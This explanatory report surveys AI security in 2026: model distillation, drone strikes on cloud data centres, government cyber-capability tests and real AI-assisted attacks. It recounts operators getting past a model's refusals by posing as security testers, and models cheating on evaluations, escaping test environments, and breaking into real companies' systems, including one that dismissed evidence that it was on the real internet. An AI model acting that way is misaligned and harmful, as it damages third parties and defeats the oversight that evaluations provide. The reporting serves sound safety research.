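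The barriers around a data centre do little to stop someone from copying a model by training another on its answers, because the service has to send those answers to users. A billion tokens of answers, at 32 bits each, would pass through a 1-megabit-per-second link in about nine hours. Companies limit how much each account can ask and look for suspicious patterns of use. They can also hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a copier could learn more from it than from the final answer alone.

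On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, The Next Web, 2026). Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing ones. In talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. It is, but the companies are accused of using it in breach of their suppliers' terms.

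It is unclear how much China has gained from distillation. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an unnamed US official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in the answer they gave. If the US official is right, protecting weights to SL5 would not prevent the larger loss, through distillation, from any model that a company also sells to the public. An isolated military data centre could still protect models that are not on sale.

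### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

A state can also attack the building itself. On 1 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, which advises the industry on reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

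The blasts damaged the structures and cut off power. In some places, water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage, according to an Amazon statement quoted by Fortune (2026). Two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region went offline. Kahn (2026) reported disruption to banking and payments. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, reported that the delivery companies Careem and Talabat and the trading app Sarwa were among those that lost service or slowed down. Its own website also failed, and came back after staff moved it to another Amazon region and restored the missing data from their own systems.

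Amazon strongly recommended that customers in the area move to regions in the United States, Europe or Asia-Pacific. At the end of April it expected repairs in the UAE to take several months, according to Dawn's *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in mid-September Amazon gave up on recovering anything that customers had stored only in one of the UAE zones. The Bahrain region was effectively offline, with several zones damaged, although in March Amazon had mentioned only one damaged facility there.

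Most customers had resumed work in other regions by then, using backups or data they could still reach. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. It is unclear whether the strikes interrupted any military work.

### What the strikes showed about backup

Cloud companies divide a region into zones, each with its own buildings and power supply, so that a fire or power cut should affect only one. A customer who keeps copies in two zones relies on the zones failing independently. If, for illustration, each zone has a 1% chance of failing in a given month and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1% × 1%, or one in 10,000. That calculation doesn't apply when an enemy targets the whole region, because both failures then have the same cause.

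Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, found that the usual redundancy arrangements failed in the Gulf because the attacks damaged several sites at the same time. Copies in another region fared much better. Distance protected data more than the number of copies did. A small country that insists on keeping all its data at home can't put much distance between its sites.

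An army would lose less than a bank in one respect, because the developer of a finished model still has the weights and can replace a copy destroyed in a strike. But the army can't recover its own records, or a version of the model that it customised on secret data, unless it kept copies elsewhere. It would also need spare accelerators at another site to run the model.

Security against spies makes this harder. Under the SL5 draft, an organisation can have enclaves at several sites, but it has to carry the weights between them on encrypted drives and guard every copy equally well. RAND's benchmark for SL5 puts security clearly ahead of keeping the service running, even if that means refusing to connect an outside device to fix a critical fault. That priority may be right for a company protecting its most advanced research model, but a commander in a war might accept a higher risk of theft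 to have a working system.

Windowless walls and radio shielding also don't make a building resistant to drones. The draft lists availability among its aims, but its main physical measures are meant to stop intruders and eavesdroppers. The draft also leaves open how far separate sites should share power and cooling, which matters if an enemy can disable a data centre by hitting a substation outside the fence.

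### Whether such a data centre is a lawful target

Under the main rule, Article 52 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a normally civilian building becomes a lawful target only if it meets two conditions. Its nature, location, purpose or use must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Neither Iran nor the United States has ratified the protocol, but states widely accept this definition as customary law, which binds both countries.

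A data centre that runs targeting software for an army in combat would very probably qualify as a military objective, even if a private company owns it. One that stores only the army's payroll records is much more doubtful. The United States defines the category more broadly than many of its allies do, and includes some objects that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil facilities whose revenue funds it. An adversary could use the same reasoning against American cloud companies.

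The Revolutionary Guard's stated reason isn't enough to meet the test. Amazon does sell services to the US military, but that doesn't make all its buildings military objectives. Iran would have to show that these particular data centres were contributing to military action in March, and that hitting them would bring a real advantage. The public evidence doesn't establish either. If the American forces could have moved their work to another region within minutes, the advantage might have been very small. (Whether Iran had any right to use force on the territory of the UAE and Bahrain is a separate legal question.)

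Even when a data centre is a lawful target, the attacker must take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm and must not cause harm that is excessive compared with the expected military gain. Deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property all count as harm. Lawyers disagree about whether the loss of a service counts on its own, so a day without food delivery may not count. If a hospital loses its patient records and people die as a result, those deaths count. An attacker who knows that hospitals and armed forces use the same data halls would have to take such foreseeable deaths into account.

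Article 58 of the protocol also requires defending states to keep military objectives away from densely populated areas as far as feasible, and to protect civilians under their control from the dangers of military operations. A government can reduce the risk to civilians by running military work in separate buildings, so that an enemy has less reason to attack a commercial site. The American plan to lease land on bases could increase that risk if the tenants mostly serve civilian customers, because it would put computing for banks and hospitals inside or beside places that an enemy may lawfully attack.

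## What tests show about AI and cyberattacks

Governments can test whether a model can break into computer networks by letting it attack systems that nobody depends on and recording how far it gets. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) publish most of the detailed results. In 2024, the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. By April 2026, a model had taken over a simulated company network by itself.

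Nearly all these tests measure what a model does on its own once someone has told it to attack. They don't measure uplift, which is how much the model helps human hackers. That would require comparing hackers who have the model with hackers who have only their usual tools. A skilled intruder who steps in when the model gets stuck might achieve far more than the model does alone, while a novice may not know what to target with it.

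### Questions and puzzles

The least realistic tests are questions about computer security, which a model answers from memory. They are easy to run and mark, but a model that can describe a kind of flaw may be unable to find one in a working system. UK AISI began with chat-based tests in 2023 and has since moved on to practical ones.

Questions are still useful for finding out what a model refuses to do. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), testers gave 30 openly malicious requests to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released that June. It refused most of them, even when the testers added a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around refusals. But it refused none of ten practical attack tasks with no stated malicious purpose. Someone may therefore be more likely to get help with an attack if they leave out the motive.

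Capture-the-flag puzzles test practical skill. Testers hide a piece of text, the "flag", inside a small computer system, and the model has to find and use a weakness to retrieve it. UK AISI has 96 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. A data analyst with little security knowledge could solve the easiest, while the hardest, at expert level, require ten or more years' experience. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them in 73% of its attempts.

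CAISI uses 285 difficult puzzles from a platform that Arizona State University developed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71% of them, Mythos Preview 66%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 48% and GLM-5.2 39%. Each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview is too small to show which is better.

The time horizons in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put such results on a single scale. UK AISI measures each task by how long an expert would need for it. A model's horizon is the length of task that it completes 80% of the time, which for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. The difference is larger than it sounds:

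- Doubling every 8 months for two years gives 2^(24 ÷ 8) = 8 times the original horizon.
- Doubling every 4.7 months for two years gives 2^(24 ÷ 4.7), or about 34 times.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but AISI couldn't tell whether a faster trend had begun because its tasks had become too easy. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. The task times are also approximate, because AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest.

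Puzzles leave out most of an intruder's work. Each tests one skill on a small system that the tester knows is vulnerable. The model doesn't have to choose a target, recognise when a system has no way in, or keep track of an operation that lasts for days.

### Flaws in real software

Other tests use real software. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then tries to write an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw. Testers check 16 milestones for each flaw, from reaching the faulty code to "arbitrary code execution", where an attacker can run any program on the target.

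In July 2026 CAISI gave Mythos Preview a score of 57%, GPT-5.5 41%, Opus 4.8 38% and GLM-5.2 21%. These scores are the share of milestones each model reached, not the share of attacks that worked. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, a score of 32%, even though it never achieved arbitrary code execution. The strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The same assessment gave GLM-5.2 24%, three points above its earlier score, so small gaps between models mean little.

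ExploitBench tells the model where the flaw is, so it doesn't test whether the model can find one. Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, tested this by giving models compiled programs without the original source code. Its paper *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that both American and Chinese models scored near the maximum when staff had planted a flaw in a small program. The harder test used a real, previously unseen flaw in a large software library, and nine leading models scored zero. Only Anthropic's most advanced models spotted the flaw, and only Claude Mythos 5 understood it well enough to build an exploit. Another model examined the right component and dismissed it as safe. One flaw can't show how often any model would find others, but the result suggests that a model's score on planted flaws is a poor predictor of how well it finds real ones.

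Attackers often don't need to discover a flaw themselves, because a published fix can reveal it. Epoch AI, a research group, tested this with Firefox, whose developers publish some security fixes before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that Z.ai's newer open-weight model, GLM-5.3, turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. This may be the most worrying result of its kind, because an attacker would need neither a secret flaw nor access to a closed model. Developers can respond by shortening the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it.

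### Attacks on a simulated network

A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks. The model has to combine many skills, and a step it can't manage may block everything after it. UK AISI built two ranges, and its first reported results covered seven models. The better known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to gain full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each attempt ends when the model has used 100 million tokens.

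| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Attempts that finished |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version (April 2026) | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026, open-weight) | 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026, open-weight) | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Strongest US models in the July 2026 comparison | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range and GPT-5.5 was the second, each in three of ten attempts. A later version of Mythos Preview, sold under the same name, finished in six of ten. By the time UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3, four publicly released closed models had finished the range. Kimi K3 was apparently the first open-weight model to do so. As of 25 November 2026, UK AISI's blog listed no newer range scores, so its published figures do not cover later models such as OpenAI's GPT-6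 Astra.

The second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial systems. The later version was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A real plant may have unusual equipment and safety systems that work independently of its computers, so this result doesn't show that a model could cause physical damage.

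AI attempts at an attack are cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full run on The Last Ones at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. None of these four models finished the range, so those prices cover only part of an attack. Still, ten runs at $85 cost $850, which is little compared with 20 hours of an expert's time. The figures are based on advertised prices, and costs would differ for someone running an open-weight model on their own machines.

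The ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company network. They have no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and a model is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. The designers also made sure there was a route to full control. UK AISI therefore concludes only that the best models can attack small, weakly defended networks after someone has given them access. Many small businesses, clinics and local councils probably have networks like that.

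### Booz Allen's index

Booz Allen tried to make its test more realistic. In August 2026 it ranked 18 American and Chinese models by averaging two scores, one for finding flaws and one for progress through a seven-stage attack on a live company-style network. Each model controlled an attacking machine and issued commands one at a time. In some runs it had a stolen employee login, and in others it had to break in from outside. The testers measured its progress using network traffic, security logs and intrusion sensors, so a model could not raise its score by falsely reporting success.

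The six highest scores were:

| Model | Finding flaws | Attacking the network | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | 80 |
| Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | 46 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 | 38 |
| Kimi K3 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| GLM-5.2 | 27 | 47 | 37 |

With a stolen login, Mythos gained administrator control of the network in every attempt, and three other models did so at least once. Mythos was also the only model to gain that control from outside the network, though about two-thirds of the 18 models reliably got into the network without a login.

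Models with the same overall index score can have different abilities. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3 both scored 38. Of the two, only Muse Spark took over the whole network, but Kimi K3 was much better at finding flaws. Eight of the lower-ranked models scored zero for finding flaws. That is hard to reconcile with Booz Allen's statement that models of every kind did very well on the planted flaw, and the company doesn't explain the difference.

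How well a model carries out cyberattacks also depends on the software around it. The models in the ranking had almost no supporting software, and Claude Sonnet 5 came fifteenth. When the testers connected Claude Sonnet to an attack harness, software that gives a model tools, memory and feedback on its own actions, it rivalled Mythos. A government that tests a model only without such software could therefore badly underestimate what a competent programmer can do with it.

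Booz Allen describes its network as defended but doesn't mention anyone responding to the attacks during the ranking. In separate tests, it found that coordinated defences designed to deceive an attacking model cut the attackers' success by more than 95%. It doesn't give the number of trials or the success rate without these defences, so the figure is hard to apply elsewhere.

The company sells cyber services to the US government and would benefit from the faster spending on AI defence that it recommends. It also gives no calculation for its forecast that within six months most models will be able to carry out a full attack. Both are reasons for caution about the forecast. The company's measurements deserve more weight because they broadly match the government tests on which models are most capable.

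### What a 30% success rate means

The first version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of its ten attempts. Suppose that its true success rate is 30% and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is then:

1. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.
2. The chance that all ten fail is 0.7^10, or about 0.03.
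3. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.03 = 0.97, or 97%.

An attacker who can retry cheaply and without consequences may therefore find a model that succeeds 30% of the time nearly as useful as one that always succeeds. But ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate precisely. If a model succeeds three times in ten, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 7% to 65%. At 7%, ten more attempts would produce at least one success only about half the time.

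The attempts may also not be independent, because they all use the same model with the same weaknesses. In an extreme case, a model could always break into 30% of networks and never into the other 70%. Ten attempts on a network chosen at random would then have the same 30% chance of success as one attempt, because the later attempts would repeat the first result. Real models fall between this extreme and full independence. An operator who changes the instructions after each failure makes the attempts less alike, which should raise the chance that one succeeds.

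A defender changes the sum further. Suppose that half of all failed attempts set off an alarm and that the owner then shuts the attacker out for good. Each attempt now has a 30% chance of success, a 35% chance of failing unnoticed and a 35% chance of ending the whole operation. The attacker can try again only after an unnoticed failure:

0.30 + (0.35 × 0.30) + (0.35² × 0.30) + … ≈ 0.46

Ten permitted attempts now give a 46% chance of success, and the first three provide nearly all of it. (The detection rate is invented. A good security team might also catch some attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, which would lower the figure again.)

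This gives much more protection to an organisation that a spy has singled out than to everyone else. A criminal gang that doesn't care whom it robs can move on to another target after being caught. If it attacks ten companies once each, and each attack has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is back to 97%.

### How far open-weight models trail

Because nobody can cut off the users of an open-weight model, defenders want to know how long they have before one matches today's best closed models. The answer depends on the test:

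- AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on puzzles, and one released just under seven months earlier on its ranges. For open-weight models from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.
- CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which came out four months before it.
- In October 2026, Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3, then the top open-weight model on its cyber index, where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier.

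CAISI combines results from several tests using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty at the same time. On its scale, a model with a 400-point lead over another has ten times the odds of solving a task. For example, a 400-point gain would raise a model's chance of solving a task from 50% (even odds) to about 91% (odds of ten to one). The method allows comparisons between models that took different tests, but it can't make up for missing data. Kimi K3's position is based on ExploitBench alone, so it has a wider margin of error than the other models' positions.

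The gap Epoch AI found in cyber ability is longer than the four-month gap it found in general ability in May. This may mean hacking is harder to copy than other skills, but the two estimates come from different months and cover different models.

Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, so an open-weight equivalent would appear in October or November if the earlier gap of six or seven months held. However, AISI warned that this gap doesn't predict whether open-weight developers will match Mythos Preview's jump in capability. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 succeeded once, about three months after Mythos Preview's first three successes, but it completed fewer steps on average.

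Refusals do little to widen the gap. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks set by SaferAI, a safety non-profit. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of UK AISI's puzzles, but the testers got around this by asking again.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can instead try to make an open-weight model worse at hacking before releasing it. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026, with the weights to follow by 4 November. Its staff had noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as they trained it more, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced this ability to security material in the general training data and a set of security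 tasks in its reinforcement learning. The company removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

It then compared versions with and without the removed material on its own test, which used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives scores for two older or rival models as well:

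| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled Kimi K3's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the 57 points that the new training had added to its score. The model still solved about four in five of the tasks, which makes it a capable tool for attackers.

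Moonshot wants to keep open-weight releases from pushing the limits of cyber ability, a narrower aim than making the model harmless. It judges Kimi K3.1 Pro weaker than closed models that have been public for at least three months. By that standard, the cuts made sense. V4.1-Flash was already available and scored higher, so judging the release by its score alone overstates how much it added to what attackers could download. Moonshot also argues that defenders benefit, for example when they check old code that rarely gets a security review.

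It is unclear how durable the removal of these skills is, since someone with suitable data could train them back in. Outsiders can test the released model, but they would also need the earlier version, with the skills intact, to repeat the comparison that shows the removal's effect.

Z.ai's experience suggests why it is hard to remove hacking ability from a model. In August 2026 the company said GLM-5.3 had "emergent cyber capabilities", and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company attributing every gain over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model. If hacking ability comes largely from being good at programming, a developer can't remove all of it without making the model worse at the work customers want.

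### Where the scores mislead

Testers often get less out of a model than an attacker would. When UK AISI calculates time horizons, it limits each puzzle attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare old and new models fairly. GPT-5.5 fell short on one of the six longest puzzles under that limit, but solved it on every attempt when the limit was removed. The limit on the ranges is 40 times higher, and AISI still expects that the newest models would get further with more tokens. AISI also uses only simple supporting software, and it made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models.

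The tests can overstate what an ordinary customer gets from a closed model. CAISI measured the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, because refusals would have hidden what the models can do, but the public uses versions with those safeguards on. The scores are more relevant to someone who steals the weights, has special access or finds a way around the safeguards. Booz Allen found that OpenAI's general model refused a task that involved avoiding detection, while a version tuned for cyber work carried it out.

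A model may also have seen a test's answers in its training data, because public tests such as ExploitBench use flaws that people have already repaired and discussed online. CAISI keeps some tests private for this reason. On a private programming test, GLM-5.2 did much worse than Opus 4.6, although its developer, Z.ai, had ranked it above the newer Opus 4.7 on programming. This shows how much results can depend on the choice of test, though it doesn't prove that GLM-5.2 had memorised the public tests.

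Some models cheat during tests. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Constantin recounts that Kimi K3 escaped from a restricted test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online. A score earned this way does not measure the intended skill, though the escape may show a more dangerous one. In a few cases, models broke into real outside systems during tests.

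The lack of defenders is harder to correct for, because tests on an undefended range can't show how a model would cope with people trying to stop it. UK AISI plans ranges with active monitoring and staff or software that respond to attacks in real time. It needs them soon because the best models already finish The Last Ones in most attempts, and testers can't use a range that every strong model completes to tell which model is more dangerous.

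## AI in real cyber operations

A successful attack on a real network is stronger evidence of AI capability than a score on UK AISI's cyber ranges, which lack the staff, alarms and unfamiliar equipment of real networks. But nobody counts such attacks systematically. An AI company sees only the hackers who use its own models, a security company sees mainly its customers' networks, and governments publish what they choose. Attacks that fail without being noticed are rarely recorded.

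### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed hackers using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into organisations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. Over ten days Anthropic banned the accounts, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

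Human operators chose the targets, when to move from exploring a network to attacking it, and which data to take. Claude carried out most of the other steps, including mapping networks, finding flaws, and sorting the stolen data by intelligence value. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. The operators got past Claude's refusals by posing as security testers.

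Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The company inferred this from the speed, volume and pattern of requests and doesn't publish the calculation. The figure measures effort rather than importance. A person might take only five minutes to pick a ministry to attack, but there would be no operation without that decision.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting stolen logins that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered this unreliability an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

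Outsiders could check very little of the account. Anthropic named no victims, published no technical traces that other defenders could look for, and didn't explain why it blamed China. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the company nevertheless had "high confidence" in that attribution. AI CERTs notes that some researchers urged caution because there was so little independent validation. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the account, since it argued that defenders now need models like Claude.

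The campaign very probably happened. Anthropic had told the authorities and some of the victims, who could have contradicted it, and it admitted that its own product did the hacking. But the public has only the company's word for China's role and for how much of the work Claude did.

### A Russian group and a criminal one

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one case, a group spied on Ukrainian and European governments, armed forces and drone makers. Anthropic linked the group to Russia because one operator spoke Russian and because the group's targets and working habits fitted Russian state espionage. The company said this was consistent with public reporting that ties the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic gave outsiders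 more to check this time by naming the malware and publishing technical indicators. Microsoft had separately described part of the same activity in July 2026.

The group targeted more than 20 organisations, counting those it had only scouted or planned to attack. Anthropic gives no total for successful breaches, but the thefts it lists are substantial:

- email records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office;
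- the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, and the complete development software for a drone's vision system;
- more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

The hackers used AI at every stage, and people stepped in mainly to refine the instructions. When a security product recognised the group's malware, AI agents reworked the malware until the product no longer detected it. Defenders have long relied on new detections to slow attackers, because replacing a tool took time and money. Anthropic argues that, "at least in theory", a capable group can now replace its tools faster than defenders can recognise them.

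The criminal cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment not to leak it. One affiliate broke into a software provider and used that access to steal data from about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, the affiliate also collected login tokens from more than 40 companies, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Other affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and got into airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records.

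Anthropic concludes that attackers no longer need to be highly skilled to carry out sophisticated attacks. It tries to judge uplift by how much AI increased an operation's speed, scale and depth, but it has no comparison group. ShinyHunters was already known for very large thefts, so some of the thefts might have happened without AI. The speed is harder to explain without AI, especially where one affiliate was sorting through dozens of companies at once.

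The hackers behind these intrusions used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its more capable Mythos-class models, which scored highest in the government tests and are harder to get. Anthropic stresses that it picked the most notable cases, not typical ones. It also examined a broader sample of 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The most dangerous users stood out more for how they organised AI agents into a working operation than for their technical skill.

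### What Google, Microsoft and others found

In May 2026 Google reported that criminals had used AI to find and weaponize a software flaw (Pan, in *Criminal Hackers Used AI to Find, Weaponize Software Flaw, Google Says*). Google had never before found evidence of AI in such an attack. The company disrupted the attack and didn't believe the hackers had used its own model, Gemini, according to *Google ai zero day exploit stopped* (2026), a copy of a Verge story on thevergetoday.pages.dev.

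By September the cases involved whole operations. Google's investigators described a suspected criminal who broke into one organisation's cloud systems and then set up AI agents that compromised thousands of login credentials in under six hours. The agents fixed technical problems without an operator, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026).

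In November Google attributed what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack to Russian-speaking hackers. The tools worked on their own but left obvious traces (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The hackers' language does not show that they worked for the Russian state. A year earlier, Anthropic had also claimed a first, for an attack carried out "largely" without human intervention, and there is no agreed definition for deciding between such claims. Google also found an AI hacking tool in an intrusion in the US aerospace sector, and described Chinese and North Korean hackers using AI to analyse stolen information and impersonate recruiters (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*).

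Several companies have independently reported attacks with the same ready-made software, which makes these cases more credible than any single company's account. One such product is CyberStrikeAI, which directs many AI agents at once:

- The security companies CrowdStrike and Kaspersky tied it and a similar platform, ARTEX, to Chinese-linked hackers, as Zorz (2026), in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*, reports.
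- TrendAI, another security company, found it in use against targets in Japan, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026).
- Microsoft linked it to a break-in at an internet provider, where the intruders compromised three servers within 13 minutes and reached subscriber records (The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026)).

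A security team that took an hour to answer an alarm would have been too late at the internet provider. The shared software also makes it harder to identify attackers. Investigators used to recognise a group partly by the tools it built for itself, which they can't do when spies and criminals use the same product.

### What governments have confirmed

Government reports of AI attacks are useful evidence because agencies have less reason than security companies to advertise such attacks, but the reports give little detail. Switzerland confirmed its first five cyberattacks involving AI agents in November 2026. Four succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). The true success rate of AI attacks is probably lower than 80%, because organisations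 investigate breaches much more thoroughly than failed attempts, which probably left many failures involving AI uncounted.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that by November it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving AI attack platforms. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators. A spokesperson wouldn't say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). Greig also mentions recent breaches in the same period at the Defense, Treasury and Justice departments, among others, but the timing alone doesn't show that the hackers used AI.

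### Break-ins during safety tests

Some of the best-documented intrusions of 2026 happened by accident while AI companies were testing unreleased models. To measure how well the models could hack, the companies gave them fictional targets, but in several tests the models entered the systems of real organisations.

The accidents came to light after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. The models then entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)).

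Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). It found a fourth in August. Google confirmed three break-ins by Gemini (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026), and Meta confirmed one (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026).

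| Model | What it did | What it did after signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target, in four runs, and reached a database of live records | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems ran, then entered a security company's systems | Concluded it was still in a simulation and continued |
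| Anthropic research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into third parties' systems | Anthropic hadn't yet analysed it in depth |
| Gemini | Entered three companies' systems | Stopped |
| Meta model, reportedly Muse Spark 1.1 | Entered a company's systems and altered them | Unclear |

All the incidents in the table took place in tests built by Irregular, the security-assessment company. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, they did. A sealed network would have prevented all of these break-ins. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of the company's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, which helps explain why nobody noticed them at the time.

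The break-ins show that models can get into working systems without human help, but they are weaker evidence that any particular model is exceptionally dangerous. Irregular points out that the company whose name matched the fictional target lacked several common protections, so most frontier models could have attacked it easily. Anthropic likewise says Claude used only basic techniques. Perhaps more worrying, neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by its July report had detected the intrusion. OpenAI's case is stronger evidence of capability, because the models defeated a barrier meant to contain them.

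The models were trying to complete an exercise and nobody had chosen these organisations as victims, so the break-ins weren't a hostile campaign. Counting them alongside the Russian espionage would inflate the number of attackers. But the harm was real, and bad isolation only partly explains the break-ins. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the model's behaviour. It withdrew that judgement in September after finding that Mythos 5 had explained away strong evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers replayed the incident with clearer clues, the model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

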